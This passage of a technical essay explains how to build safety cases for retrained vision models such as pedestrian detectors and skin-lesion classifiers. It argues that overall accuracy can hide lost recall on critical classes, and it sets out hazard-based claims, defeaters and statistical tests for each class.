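The ISO standards for vehicles divide the work differently. Under ISO 21448, when the system's function changes, engineers return to the requirements and do a new risk analysis. That standard excludes attacks, so security engineers follow a separate one, ISO/SAE 21434. If they retrain a detector to resist attacks, someone has to recognise that this also changes how it performs when there is no attack, and tell the safety team. Otherwise, the safety case may keep its old recall figures even though both teams followed their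 standards.

Bloomfield and colleagues offer a template for arguing that a changed system is still safe. The developer has to show that the change is adequate and that the team has implemented and deployed it correctly. They also distinguish *undercutting* defeaters, which weaken the support for a claim, from *rebutting* defeaters, which are evidence that the claim is false. A team that retrains a detector but still relies on the old model's test results has an undercutting defeater. If new tests show that the detector now misses 9% of road workers, they rebut a claim that it misses no more than 7% of any group.

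Under the FDA's 2017 guidance on software changes, a manufacturer generally does not need a new clearance for a change that only strengthens cybersecurity, but it has to check that the change has no other effect on the device. Adversarial training would seldom qualify, because it usually changes accuracy on ordinary images. The manufacturer may then need a new clearance, depending on how significant the change is. Alternatively, the FDA can approve a plan for future changes in advance, including the tests that each new version must pass. Such a plan could require a minimum sensitivity for melanoma after every retraining.

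Article 15 of the AI Act names adversarial examples among the threats that developers must address where appropriate, so it could lead a developer to use adversarial training. The retrained system then needs a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements, if the original assessment did not foresee the change and the change affects compliance. A developer who reports only overall accuracy might therefore conclude that nothing relevant has changed, even if sensitivity for a rare disease has dropped.

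FMVSS 127 applies to the finished vehicle and has no special provision for retraining for security. The rule's practical effect after a software update therefore depends on whether the manufacturer repeats the braking tests. AftermarketNews reports that NHTSA also expects businesses that alter or repair vehicles not to make them violate the standard.

### The case for an overall threshold

One argument for a single overall threshold is simplicity. Borg and colleagues chose their detector by its average precision alone. They considered adding measures for gender, size and driving conditions, but decided that a simpler measure would make the safety case easier to understand. A single figure also makes it easier to compare models from different developers, who may divide their data into classes and slices differently.

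An overall threshold is also harder to meet by improving one class at the expense of the rest. If approval depended only on recall for pedestrians, a developer could lower the detector's confidence threshold until it found nearly all of them, but the car would then brake for shadows and signposts. A developer could also pick slices after seeing the results and omit the bad ones. An average covers every example in the test set, including classes that nobody thought to list as critical. Hawkins and colleagues make the related point that developers must maintain acceptable overall performance, because a system without it would be unfit for use even if it were safe.

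But developers can also tune an average by changing the test set. SMIRK's published miss rate divides the number of missed pedestrians by the number of all images, including those without a pedestrian. Adding more images without pedestrians would lower the rate even if the detector found no more pedestrians. The rate also depends on the mix of pedestrians. Within 50 metres, SMIRK would have exceeded its 7% limit if every pedestrian in the test had been the construction worker, but passed with a rate of about 0.3% if every one had been the woman. Overall figures are therefore comparable only between models tested on the same images, or at least on the same mix of classes and conditions.

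There are more direct ways to stop developers from favouring one class. SMIRK limits false detections as well as misses, so its developers could not meet the requirements by reporting pedestrians everywhere. They could also have set a separate limit for each important slice before testing. An overall threshold still helps alongside such limits because a large drop in average accuracy may reveal a problem in a class that the hazard analysis overlooked. With only an overall threshold, a braking system would have passed even if it missed one kind of pedestrian more often than its safety requirements allow.

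## Building a claim for one hazard

The standards leave developers to decide which errors matter and how many are acceptable, so a safety case depends on how well they argue from the hazard to the limit on errors. In the example used here, the hazard is a car failing to brake for a person in its path. The car has a camera and a detector, which a security team has adversarially trained. The car and its test results are fictional, but the methods that link the hazard to the detector are published.

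### From the hazard to the detector's errors

*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) traces an accident back through a chain of causes. A *cause*, such as a lack of suitable training data, produces an *insufficiency*, a lasting weakness in the trained model. The weakness has no effect until a *triggering condition*, such as low sun, leads to an *error*, a wrong output for a particular image. An error becomes a *failure* only if later processing does not correct it and the error can make the car do something unsafe.

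Engineers can break this chain in several places, and Burton sorts their evidence accordingly. They can measure how often the whole system fails, test the model for specific weaknesses, show that checks during operation catch its errors, or show that design choices such as the training method prevent them.

Burton's example is a pedestrian detector, and the analysis lists adversarial training as a design measure against missed pedestrians. The training addresses a lack of robustness to small changes in the image, and the matching metric measures that robustness. After adversarial training, the metric would improve even if the detector missed more pedestrians on clean images. Those extra misses belong to a separate entry for poor generalisation, which lists a balanced training set as the remedy. A team that checked each measure only against its own metric would count adversarial training as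 a success. Burton's method guards against this by also checking design measures against the measured failure rate.

Four kinds of detector error can contribute to the braking hazard:

- **Missed:** the detector reports nothing where the person is.
- **Late:** it finds the person only when the car is too close to stop.
- **Misplaced:** it puts a person who is in the lane on the pavement.
- **Mislabelled:** it finds the person but names the wrong class, and the car reacts wrongly.

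Failing to detect a vehicle in one image rarely matters, but failing in several consecutive images can. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) describes highway tests in which the vehicle ahead disappeared from the car's perception for more than 0.4 seconds, and 27.3% of the tests ended in a collision. When the vehicle reappeared, the controller treated it as a new object, so braking began 0.6 seconds late on average. At 50 km/h, a car travels more than 8 metres in that time.

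The danger of a miss also depends on where the object is. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) scores missed objects by how hard the car would have to brake or steer to avoid them. One missed vehicle in the car's own lane received the maximum braking score, although a gentle lane change would have avoided it. Two missed objects on the opposite side of the road also had high braking scores. The claim therefore has to specify which people are in danger, as well as count the misses.

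A car may fail to brake even if its detector finds everyone. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) tested a braking method in simulation and counted how often it commanded braking when a collision was avoidable. It did so in 99.95% of 140,292 cases with a braking vehicle ahead, but in only 75.80% of 34,663 cases with something crossing the car's path. One reason is that the method treats a narrow pedestrian as urgent only when the gap is already small. The pooled rate is 95.2%, which would obscure the more than 8,000 crossing cases in which the method did not command braking.

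### Why a class is not a hazard

A claim about the class "pedestrian" would not cover everyone exposed to the braking hazard. nuScenes is a widely used set of driving recordings. According to the supplement to *nuScenes* (2020), its detection task counts adults, children, construction workers and police officers as pedestrians, but puts wheelchairs, pushchairs and personal mobility devices in a "void" category that detectors do not have to find. A detector could therefore miss every wheelchair user and still have perfect recall for pedestrians.

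Argoverse's *3D Object Detection* defines a pedestrian differently, as a person who is not driving or riding in or on a vehicle, and includes people who are sitting or lying down. A team that switches datasets may therefore change the meaning of its claim even if the wording stays the same. To measure accuracy on wheelchair users separately, a team needs images that label them as such. *PMMA* (2026) provides outdoor images with separate labels for users of wheelchairs, canes and walkers.

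The class can also be too strict, since a car that brakes for cyclists will still stop for a pedestrian labelled as a cyclist. Whether such an error is harmless depends on how the rest of the system uses the label. In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, outside a crosswalk (US National Transportation Safety Board, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, 2019). According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, radar detected her about six seconds before the impact, but the system could classify someone as a pedestrian only near a crosswalk. It alternated between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "unknown object". Whenever it labelled her "vehicle" or "bicycle", it predicted that she would travel along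 the neighbouring lane rather than across the car's path.

Some designers avoid the problem by not classifying obstacles. In *Radar Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2026), radar locates an obstacle and the camera only checks that something is there. The system braked in every staged test with a real threat, but also in all three sessions set up without one. Ignoring classes removes mislabelling as a cause of failure, but the car still needs some way to tell a person from a harmless object.

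Which classes matter also depends on who could be harmed. *ROD-Dataset* (2026) is for devices that warn visually impaired pedestrians of obstacles. Missing a fire hydrant is dangerous for these pedestrians, but it matters less in a car's braking system. People and cars make up 36.2% of the objects in the dataset's test set, and a detector could have high overall recall while missing every hydrant.

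For the braking hazard, the relevant group is everyone the car could hit, including wheelchair users and people pushing bicycles. The detector *finds* a person if it reports a box within 50 centimetres of the person's true position and gives the box any label the car would brake for.

### A recall limit with conditions

The detector has to confirm that a person is there while the car is still farther away than its stopping distance. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) likewise asks for stable detection before that point. At 50 km/h, a car covers 13.9 metres a second. If it takes half a second to react and then brakes at 6 m/s², it stops after about 23 metres. If the detector starts looking for people at 50 metres, it has 27 metres, or 1.9 seconds, to confirm that someone is there, which gives it 19 images at 10 images a second.

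The harder question is how many images the detector may get wrong. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, derives such a limit for an aircraft system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a "no entry" sign. The system confirms a sign if the detector finds it in at least 6 of 12 images, so it fails if there are 7 or more misses. If p is the probability of a miss in one image and the misses are independent, the probability of failure is

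$$P(\text{failure}) = \sum_{i=7}^{12} \binom{12}{i}\, p^{\,i}\,(1-p)^{12-i}$$

The safety analysis allows no more than 2 failures in 10,000 taxi operations. The formula reaches that limit when p is about 12.4%. Pai leaves a margin and sets p at no more than 10%, which means a recall of at least 90% for each image.

Suppose the car uses the same rule of 6 in 12 images and its hazard analysis also allows 2 failures in 10,000 encounters. That limit is reasonable only if the driver is still watching the road, just as Pai assumes the pilots are looking for signs themselves. A driverless car would need a much stricter limit.

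The formula is very sensitive to the miss rate. With p = 3%, it gives about 1.5 failures in 100 million encounters. With p = 13%, it gives 2.7 in 10,000, which is roughly 18,000 times as many and above the limit. But consecutive images of the same person are not independent. If the detector either always or never found a given person, the car would fail in 3% or 13% of encounters. The real rates lie between these percentages and the formula's results.

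Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent and assumes independence only to set the requirement, not to show that a system meets it. This caution is necessary because a system with 90% recall would fail 500 times as often as the safety objective allows if all its misses fell on the same 10% of signs. The argument therefore also needs a failure limit for whole encounters, tested on recorded sequences.

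Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) make a similar connection for cars in *The missing link*. They look for *hazardous misperception patterns*, sequences of detector errors that would cause a crash in a particular driving situation. In their example, a car travelling at 40 km/h approaches a stopped car, and a LiDAR detector scans the road 10 times a second. They show that losing the stopped car for 5 scans at the worst moment could cause a crash. A tracker keeps the stopped car on record until the detector has missed it 9 times in a row, so a crash requires at least 14 misses.

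Salay and colleagues then measured how often the detector missed a car directly ahead. In ordinary scenes it missed 5.2%, which they raised to 6.7% to allow for sampling error. For an approach lasting up to 55 scans, a formula like Pai's puts the probability of 14 or more misses at about 1 in 87,000. Unlike ordinary recall, this measure excludes misses of other cars in the scene, so it relates directly to one kind of crash.

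With these pieces, the claim for the braking hazard becomes specific enough to test:

> At speeds up to 50 km/h, in daylight and dry weather, the detector finds at least 90% of people who are 23 to 50 metres ahead and in or entering the car's lane. This applies to one named version of the weights, at the confidence threshold used in the car.

### Why the argument from average accuracy fails

The team tests the detector on a fictional set of 10,000 objects, each from a different recording. The set includes 300 pedestrians, all within the conditions of the claim, and every error on a pedestrian is one that would keep the car from braking. Version 1 of the detector had ordinary training, and version 2 had adversarial training. These are the results on clean images:

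| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 96.0% | 95.2% |
| Errors on the other 9,700 objects | 391 | 441 |
| Missed pedestrians | 9 | 39 |
| Recall for pedestrians | 97.0% | 87.0% |

The company's threshold for overall accuracy is 95%, so its safety case argues:

1. The car brakes for a person only if the detector finds that person.
2. A detector with an overall accuracy of at least 95% finds people often enough.
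3. Version 2 has an overall accuracy of 95.2%.
4. Therefore, version 2 finds people often enough.

Premise 1 describes how the car works, and premise 3 is a correct measurement. The argument fails at premise 2, which is true only if the detector does about as well on people as on everything else. If version 2 had the same error rate for every class, it would miss about 14 pedestrians, but it misses 39. With its 441 errors on other objects, it could have missed 59 pedestrians and still passed. A detector that missed all 300 pedestrians but made no other errors would also pass, with a score of 97%.

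Premise 2 did no harm while the company used version 1, whose recall for pedestrians was higher than its overall accuracy. In version 2, adversarial training made recall for pedestrians lower than overall accuracy, but an assessor who had accepted the argument for version 1 might see no reason to question it for version 2.

Burton's definition of the failure rate shows what has gone wrong. Let A(i) mean that input i meets the conditions of the claim, and G(i) that the model's output for it is acceptable. The measured failure rate is

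$$\lambda = \frac{\#\{i : A(i)\ \text{and not}\ G(i)\}}{\#\{i : A(i)\}}$$

For version 2, λ is 4.8% if A includes every object in the test set and 13% if A includes only people whom the car could hit. Both results are correct, but only the second concerns the braking hazard.

### Separate claims for clean and attacked images

The repaired argument replaces the average with two claims about the same people:

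1. The car can fail to brake if the detector misses a person, finds the person too late, misplaces the person or chooses a label for which the car doesn't brake.
2. The risk is acceptable if the detector meets both limits below, the car fails to confirm a person in no more than 2 of 10,000 clean encounters, and the rest of the car works as designed.
3. **Clean claim:** under the stated conditions, the detector finds at least 90% of people.
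4. **Claim under attack:** under the same conditions, it finds at least 50% of people when an attacker may change each pixel by up to 4/255, using a stated attack adapted to this detector.
5. Tests on recorded encounters meet the limit in premise 2.
6. All these results come from the weights installed in the car.
7. The team has answered every known defeater.
8. Therefore, the detector's contribution to the braking hazard is acceptable under these conditions.

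The two claims have different limits because clean images occur on every journey, whereas attacks may be rare. The second limit therefore depends on a judgement about how likely an attack is. Combining the claims into one score could again hide a loss. If version 1 detects 15% of pedestrians in attacked images and version 2 detects 65%, the average of clean and attacked recall rises from 56% to 76%, although version 2 misses more than four times as many pedestrians in normal driving.

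Neither version meets both limits. Version 1 fails under attack and version 2 fails on clean images. The argument from average accuracy concealed this conflict, and the team now has to deal with it. It could allow the car to brake automatically only at lower speeds, prevent attackers from reaching the camera's data, or train again. Suppose it repeats the adversarial training with a higher cost for missing a pedestrian, and calls the result version 3:

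| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall for pedestrians, clean | 97% | 87% | 94% | 90% |
| Recall for pedestrians, under attack | 15% | 65% | 62% | 50% |
| Overall accuracy, clean | 96.0% | 95.2% | 94.8% | none |

Version 3 meets both recall limits and misses 18 pedestrians, compared with 39 for version 2. Under the old 95% threshold for average accuracy, version 2 would have passed and version 3 would have failed. The safety case should still include the average as context. Its fall to 94.8% means that version 3 makes more errors on other objects, and the team should find out which ones. Confusing vans with lorries may matter little, but missing motorcycles would be another hazard to examine.

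Penalizing misses more heavily can also lead a detector to report people who are not there, so unnecessary braking needs its own claim. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) treats unnecessary braking as a separate hazard under ISO 21448 and derives a limit from the average distance human drivers travel between rear-end collisions. Version 3 would have to meet a limit of this kind before the company could use it.

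### Defeaters and the evidence that answers them

Even with the right claims, the evidence can be misleading. These are the main reasons to doubt it:

| Defeater | Evidence that answers it |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training has lowered recall for people, even though average accuracy is still high. | Results for the old and new weights on the same clean images, at the threshold used in the car |
| The detector misses some kinds of people, or people in some conditions, much more often than others. | Limits for slices chosen before the test, and a search for patterns among the misses |
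| The test labels leave out people whom the car could hit. | A comparison of the labelling rules with the hazard, and extra test images of anyone left out |
| Tracking or another sensor fails on the same people as the detector. | Tests of the whole system on recorded encounters |

*Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard record for each defeater. It covers who raised the doubt, what it is, when and where it applies, why it matters and how the team has dealt with it. A card for the loss of accuracy on pedestrians could state that comparing versions 1 and 2 revealed it, and that missed pedestrians rose from 9 to 39. It would list version 3 as the remedy, the 18 remaining misses as the residual risk, and any new training as a reason to reopen the question. Gohar and colleagues have tried the cards on two case studies, which show that engineers can use them but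 not that they make systems safer.

#### Hidden slices

Suppose 30 of the 300 pedestrians are partly behind parked cars. If version 3 misses 9 of those and 9 of the other 270, its recall is 70% for people who are partly hidden and 97% for those in full view. A team can look for such weaknesses systematically by varying the pedestrian in a simulator. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) uses a pedestrian braking system as its example and varies the pedestrian's attributes, distance, direction of movement and surroundings.

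Results in one condition are poor evidence for another. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, studied LiDAR detectors that reject detections when they are too uncertain. They set the cut-off so that wrong detections of cars stayed below a limit in one condition, then applied it in another. When they treated each scan as independent, detectors exceeded some limits after a change from near to far objects and from clear weather to rain. AUROC did not fall in rain, so a team that monitored only AUROC would have missed that the limits were exceeded there.

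The cut-offs that did meet the limit after such a change rejected most of the correct detections. A team could therefore meet a limit on false alarms by making the car ignore real vehicles. Patel and Jung also repeated the analysis treating each recorded sequence as one independent unit, because scans from the same sequence resemble one another. Neither of their datasets then had enough sequences to show that any limit was met. On this evidence, a team cannot simply extend the claim for daylight and dry weather to rain.

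#### Credit for tracking and other sensors

Salay and colleagues give their tracker credit for 9 of the 14 misses that a crash requires, but they warn that their calculation applies only to typical cars. If the detector misses an unusual car once, it will probably keep missing it, so 14 misses in a row are no longer unlikely. The same may happen with a wheelchair user or a person in unusual clothes. A tracker also cannot keep track of someone the detector has never found.

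The value of a second sensor depends on which people it misses. Suppose version 3 misses 18 of the 300 pedestrians and the radar misses 15. If the failures are unrelated, they will have about 1 miss in common. But if small children and people close to parked cars are hard for both to detect, they could have as many as 15 in common. Separate recall figures for the camera and the radar don't show this overlap, so the team has to run both on the same recordings and count the people neither detects.

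Some designs increase the number of people missed. In the radar-guided system described above, as in SMIRK, the camera checks only where the radar has found something, so the car brakes only if both sensors succeed. With the same figures, the car would miss between 18 and 33 people. The camera can reduce false alarms, but it cannot find a person the radar has missed.

### A retest rule for every retraining

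As in AMLAS, every update requires new tests. For the repaired argument, the rule is:

> Any change to the weights, whatever its purpose, invalidates the clean and under-attack results. Nobody may install the new weights until those weights pass the same tests, with the same limits, for every hazard the detector can contribute to.

The rule covers both adversarial training and compressing a network to fit the car's computer, since both change the weights. A new confidence threshold doesn't change the weights, but it changes which people the car reacts to, so it should require the same tests.

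Salay and colleagues designed their safety case so that most of it does not depend on the detector, which reduces the work of updating it. The driving situations, how often they occur and the patterns of misses that would cause a crash usually stay the same when the detector changes. The team has to measure the miss rates again, but it can reuse the test images and recalculate the rest automatically.

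If a team tests twenty versions on the same images and keeps the one with the best result, some of that result will be luck. The team should choose between versions on one set of images and save another for the final test. It should also look through the new version's misses, because retraining may have created a weakness that none of the old slices covers.

### Do the claims multiply without end?

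One objection to this approach is that it has no natural stopping point. If pedestrians need their own claim, so might children, children at night, and children at night in the rain. A detector with 80 classes, tested in five kinds of light, four kinds of weather and four ranges of distance, would need 6,400 claims, and few would have enough test data.

Starting from hazards avoids most of these claims. The detector may contribute to only a few hazards, such as failing to brake for a person, failing to brake for a vehicle and braking for nothing. A condition needs a separate limit only if there is reason to expect more errors, or more harmful ones, in that condition. Confusing a van with a lorry in fog needs no claim if the car would brake for either.

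Salay and colleagues also provide a way to cover whatever remains. They treat the acceptable probability of a crash as a budget and divide it among the hazards:

$$\gamma_{\text{total}} \;\ge\; \gamma_{\text{residual}} + \sum_i \gamma_i$$

Here γ_i is the limit for crashes that involve hazard i, and γ_residual is the limit for crashes that involve none of the listed hazards. They point to a US government list of pre-crash situations as a possible basis for the residual. The list covers 99.4% of reported crashes involving light vehicles, and the remaining 0.6% would be the starting point for γ_residual. They note that this assumes data on human drivers also apply to automated ones, which is doubtful because a detector can fail in situations that a person would find easy.

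The budget also helps a team decide where more testing would be most useful. In the example of the stopped car, crowded scenes make up at most 4.3% of the driving but account for 89% of the estimated probability of a dangerous run of misses. The detector missed 4.5% of the cars in crowded scenes, compared with 5.2% in ordinary scenes, but there were only 67 crowded test scans, so Salay and colleagues had to allow for a true rate of up to 11%. More test data for crowded scenes would probably lower the estimate more than a better detector would.

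The objection is still partly right. Each additional hazard takes a share of the same budget, so the limits become stricter and harder to verify. A team that cannot test a condition well enough can leave it out of the claim and prevent the car from relying on the detector in that condition. For example, if there are too few recordings of pedestrians at night, the claim should cover only daylight, and the car should drive more slowly after dark or leave braking to the driver.

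### The same argument for malignant skin lesions

For a classifier that helps a clinic check skin lesions, the hazard is that a patient with melanoma goes home without treatment. Here too, the hazard does not match errors on the melanoma class exactly. If the classifier calls a melanoma another kind of skin cancer, the doctor will still remove it or take a biopsy. But if the task is only "melanoma or not", labeling a different dangerous cancer "not" may count as correct, and the patient may go home untreated.

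Suppose a fictional clinic tests the classifier on 1,000 lesions, of which 50 are melanomas:

| | Before adversarial training | After | After, with a lower threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed melanomas | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| False alarms | 190 | 171 | 260 |
| Overall accuracy | 80.8% | 82.3% | 73.8% |

Adversarial training raises overall accuracy here but triples missed melanomas, from 2 to 6. The clinic can get back to 2 by lowering its threshold, but accuracy then drops to 73.8%. The lower threshold finds 4 more melanomas and adds 89 false alarms, or about 22 for each extra melanoma found. Many doctors might accept that, because a false alarm usually means a biopsy, a small scar and some days of worry, whereas a missed melanoma can be fatal. But a false alarm that makes a car brake can cause a fatal crash, so the car's designers have much less freedom to accept more false alarms in exchange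 for fewer misses.

The classifier may also get only one image of each lesion, so no tracker can make up for a miss. A doctor can act as a second check, but both the doctor and the classifier can miss melanomas without dark pigment, so their errors are probably correlated. The clinic should therefore measure how many melanomas both miss.

The clinic also needs a reason to claim protection from attacks. If nobody outside the clinic can alter the images before they reach the classifier, that protection may be worth very little, and the clinic could keep the original weights and avoid the accuracy loss.

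## How much test data a per-class claim needs

The fictional clinic's classifier missed 2 of 50 melanomas, a sensitivity of 96%. With so few melanomas, the true sensitivity could be as low as 88%. The precision of an estimate for one class depends on how many examples of that class the team has tested, not on the size of the whole test set.

### Instances and misses

Suppose a detector's true recall for pedestrians is R, and the pedestrians in the test are independent of one another. The chance that it finds all n of them is Rⁿ. With a true recall of 99% or lower, it would find 299 out of 299 less than 5% of the time, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is 0.0495. A team that tests 299 pedestrians and sees no miss can therefore claim, at 95% confidence, that recall is at least 99%. In general, a test without misses needs

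$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln R}$$

instances for a confidence of C, a formula that Quality Digest calls the success run theorem. The 95% is a property of the test: a detector that falls short of the limit would pass no more than one such test in twenty.

If the detector misses k of n instances, the exact binomial bound, or Clopper–Pearson bound, is the miss rate p at which k or fewer misses would have a probability of 5%:

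$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}\,p^{\,i}(1-p)^{n-i} = 0.05$$

The team can then claim a true miss rate of at most p. The table gives the number of instances needed at 95% confidence. The last column gives the number for ten claims that must all be true together.

| Misses in the test | Recall of at least 90% | Recall of at least 99% | At least 99% in each of ten classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 299 | 528 |
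| 1 | 46 | 473 | 740 |
| 2 | 61 | 628 | 924 |
| 5 | 103 | 1,049 | 1,411 |

By the same calculation, the braking detector that missed 18 of 300 pedestrians has a recall of at least 91%, so it meets its 90% limit.

Confidence and recall are easy to mix up. Collins (2010) states in *Binomial Distribution*, a US Army Research Laboratory report, that 29 trials without a failure, or 46 with one, are enough to show 95% reliability with 90% confidence. Those numbers actually show 90% reliability with 95% confidence. Showing 95% reliability with 90% confidence would take 45 trials without a failure.

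Small tests also reject many good detectors. A detector with a true recall of 99.5% misses half as many pedestrians as a 99% requirement allows, yet it would detect all 299 pedestrians in the smaller test only 22% of the time. It would pass the larger test, which allows up to five misses in 1,049, about 57% of the time.

When a team only wants to describe a model, an ordinary margin of error is enough. A CIFAR-10 class has 1,000 test images, so an accuracy of 65% has a standard error of √(0.65 × 0.35 / 1000), or 1.5 points, and a 95% margin of about ±3 points. The 23.5-point drop in accuracy on cats in the experiment by Xu and colleagues is far larger than this margin, while differences of 1 or 2 points between repair methods fall within it. For a CIFAR-100 class, which has a tenth as many test images, the margin is about ±9 points.

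All these bounds apply to the mix of instances in the test. Because of hidden stratification, a bound on recall for melanomas may not hold for a rare subtype.

### Several claims at once

If a team tests ten independent classes at 95% confidence and all ten have miss rates just above the limit, the chance that at least one passes is 40%. Clinical trials that measure several outcomes have the same problem. FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) calculates that ten independent tests, each with a 2.5% chance of a false success, produce at least one false success about 22% of the time. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the permitted chance of error among the claims. With ten claims, the permitted chance falls from 5% to 0.5% for each, which raises the number of instances that must be tested without a miss from 299 to 528 per class.

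If a team releases a new model version only when every class passes, it doesn't need the correction, and 95% confidence per class is enough. A version that falls short on some class can be released only if that class passes its test anyway, and the chance of that is at most 5% however many other classes there are. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) apply this standard statistical argument to model releases in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*. The correction is necessary if the team makes a separate claim for each class that passes, for instance if a company approves a detector for whichever types of road user passed.

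Requiring every class to pass makes false conclusions rarer but increases the chance of missing a real benefit, as the FDA notes for clinical trials. Suppose a detector has a true recall of 99.9% in all ten classes and the team tests 299 instances of each, allowing no misses. Each class has a 74% chance of passing, but the chance that all ten pass is only 5%.

### Why the worst class looks worse than it is

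Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80% on each of ten classes, and the test has 100 images per class. The observed accuracies will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. On average, the lowest will be about 74% and the highest about 86%, so a results table would typically show a gap of 12 points between classes on which the model is equally accurate. With 1,000 images for each of the ten classes, the lowest observed accuracy averages 78%. With a hundred classes of 100 images each, it averages about 70%. The near-zero scores for the worst ImageNet class in *GF-Score* may be partly due to the same effect, since each is the lowest of a thousand estimates.

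Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found this upward bias in every common measure of disparity they examined, including the gap between best and worst and the variance across groups. For the variance, the bias has a simple form, so they could subtract it:

$$\text{corrected variance} = \text{observed variance} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{a_k(1-a_k)}{n_k}$$

Here K is the number of groups, a_k is the observed accuracy in group k, and n_k is its number of test examples. The correction is tiny for large classes. In the CIFAR-10 results of Ma and colleagues for single-step attacks, sampling error contributes at most 0.00025 to a variance of at least 0.012.

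The *bootstrap*, a common way to compute margins of error by repeatedly redrawing examples from the test set, makes the problem worse because each redraw adds noise of its own. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups that all had an accuracy of 80%, so the true variance between groups was zero. In 1,000 repetitions, the bootstrap's 95% interval never contained zero, even when they applied the correction above to each redraw. A version that also subtracts the noise from redrawing contained zero more than 99% of the time. On real income data, the usual interval indicated that a model's recall differed between racial groups and between age groups, while the corrected interval was compatible with no difference.

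Underestimating the worst class's accuracy makes a safety claim more cautious, but it can mislead a team trying to improve that class. If a class scores 74% by bad luck, and then scores 80% on new images after the team retrains the model to improve it, the retraining will seem to have worked even if it had no effect.

The team can avoid this by using the hazard analysis to name the critical classes before the test, so that bad luck doesn't affect the choice. Or it can use one set of images to find the worst class and a fresh set to measure it. In the example above, the fresh measurement would average 80%, the true value.

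### Old and new weights on the same images

To measure what adversarial training has done to a class, a team should run both versions of the model on the same images. Suppose it does so with 1,000 pedestrians:

| | New version finds | New version misses |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version finds** | 940 | 20 |
| **Old version misses** | 5 | 35 |

The old version misses 40 pedestrians and the new one 55. If these figures came from two separate sets of 1,000 pedestrians, a difference of 15 could easily be chance (p = 0.11). *McNemar's test* uses only the 25 pedestrians on whom the versions disagree, of whom the new version missed 20 and the old version 5. If the versions were equally good, each would be equally likely to miss any one of these pedestrians, and a split at least this uneven would occur only 0.4% of the time. Testing both versions on the same pedestrians helps this much because they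 mostly miss the same people. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) explains that the test's ability to detect a difference depends on the number of images, the size of the difference and how often the models agree.

Testing both versions on the same cases does not make up for a very small test set. The clinic's missed melanomas rose from 2 to 6 after adversarial training. Even if those 6 included the original 2, so that all 4 changed results were new misses, the p-value would be 0.125.

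A test that finds no significant loss doesn't show that the clinic's new version is as good as the old one, because the test may have too little data to detect a loss. The less data there is, the easier it is to get this result. A safety case needs a *non-inferiority test*, which requires the team to show that any loss is smaller than a stated margin. The margin should come from the hazard analysis. If that analysis allows the detector to miss 7% of pedestrians and the old version misses 4%, the margin is at most 3 points. In the example with 1,000 pedestrians, the estimated loss is 1.5 points with a standard error of 0.5, so the team can be 95% confident that the true loss is below 1.5 + 1.645 × 0.5, or about 2.3 points. The new detector passes with a margin of 3 points but would fail with a margin of 2. Because the old version's 4% is itself an estimate, the team should also test the new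 detector directly against the 7% limit. With 55 misses in 1,000, the exact upper bound on its miss rate is 6.8%, so it passes narrowly.

Zhang and colleagues simulated a model that had become slightly worse than its margin allowed on one of 32 slices, with 512 examples per slice. A rule that released the model unless it found a significant loss released it in 99.7% of trials, while an exact non-inferiority test released it in 2.6%. With a single slice, the first rule released the bad model in 92.7% of trials. The figure rises with more slices because a Bonferroni correction, applied to tests for harm, makes each harm harder to detect. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) uses corrected tests of that kind to compare patient subgroups. They are a reasonable way to look for disparities, but failing to find a significant difference does not show that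 a subgroup is safe.

Non-inferiority tests can require a lot of data. Zhang and colleagues also retrained small networks on handwritten digits, with a margin of 3 points and only 35 to 37 test images per class. Every new version failed the test, including some with higher average accuracy than the old one. Because they used a bound that makes almost no assumptions about the data, the test would need about 6,700 images per class even if both versions scored the same. An exact test that uses how seldom the versions disagree would need far fewer.

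#### Saving labels

Images on which both versions of the model give the same answer don't affect the difference in accuracy, so they don't need labels. A test based on this principle, in *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026), needed a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 when labelling a random sample. If the versions disagree on fewer images than the margin allows, the test needs no labels, because the loss in accuracy can't be larger than the disagreement.

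That shortcut works for overall accuracy but is risky for a single class. Suppose two versions disagree on 1% of objects, and pedestrians are 3% of objects. If all the disagreements involve pedestrians, the new version might miss a third of the pedestrians. Ruling out a 3-point loss on pedestrians without labels would require overall disagreement below 0.09%, and adversarial training usually changes far more answers than that.

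Small permitted losses also add up. With a 3-point margin, five updates that each lose 2.5 points would all pass, but recall would fall by 12.5 points in total. One solution Zhang and colleagues mention is to compare every version with the same fixed reference instead of the previous version.

### One training run or several

McNemar's test compares two finished models. *BRIDGE* (2026) explains that comparing two training methods requires training several models with each method. Even with the same method, changing the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the images, gives a different model.

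For a safety case, one training run is usually enough, since the claim concerns the weights installed in the car. A claim that adversarial training lowers recall for pedestrians needs more than one. In tests by Lee and colleagues, worst-class accuracy varied by 1 to 2 points between runs. If the standard deviation between runs is 1 point, three runs of each kind of training measure the average difference to within about 2.3 points, and ten runs of each to within about 0.9.

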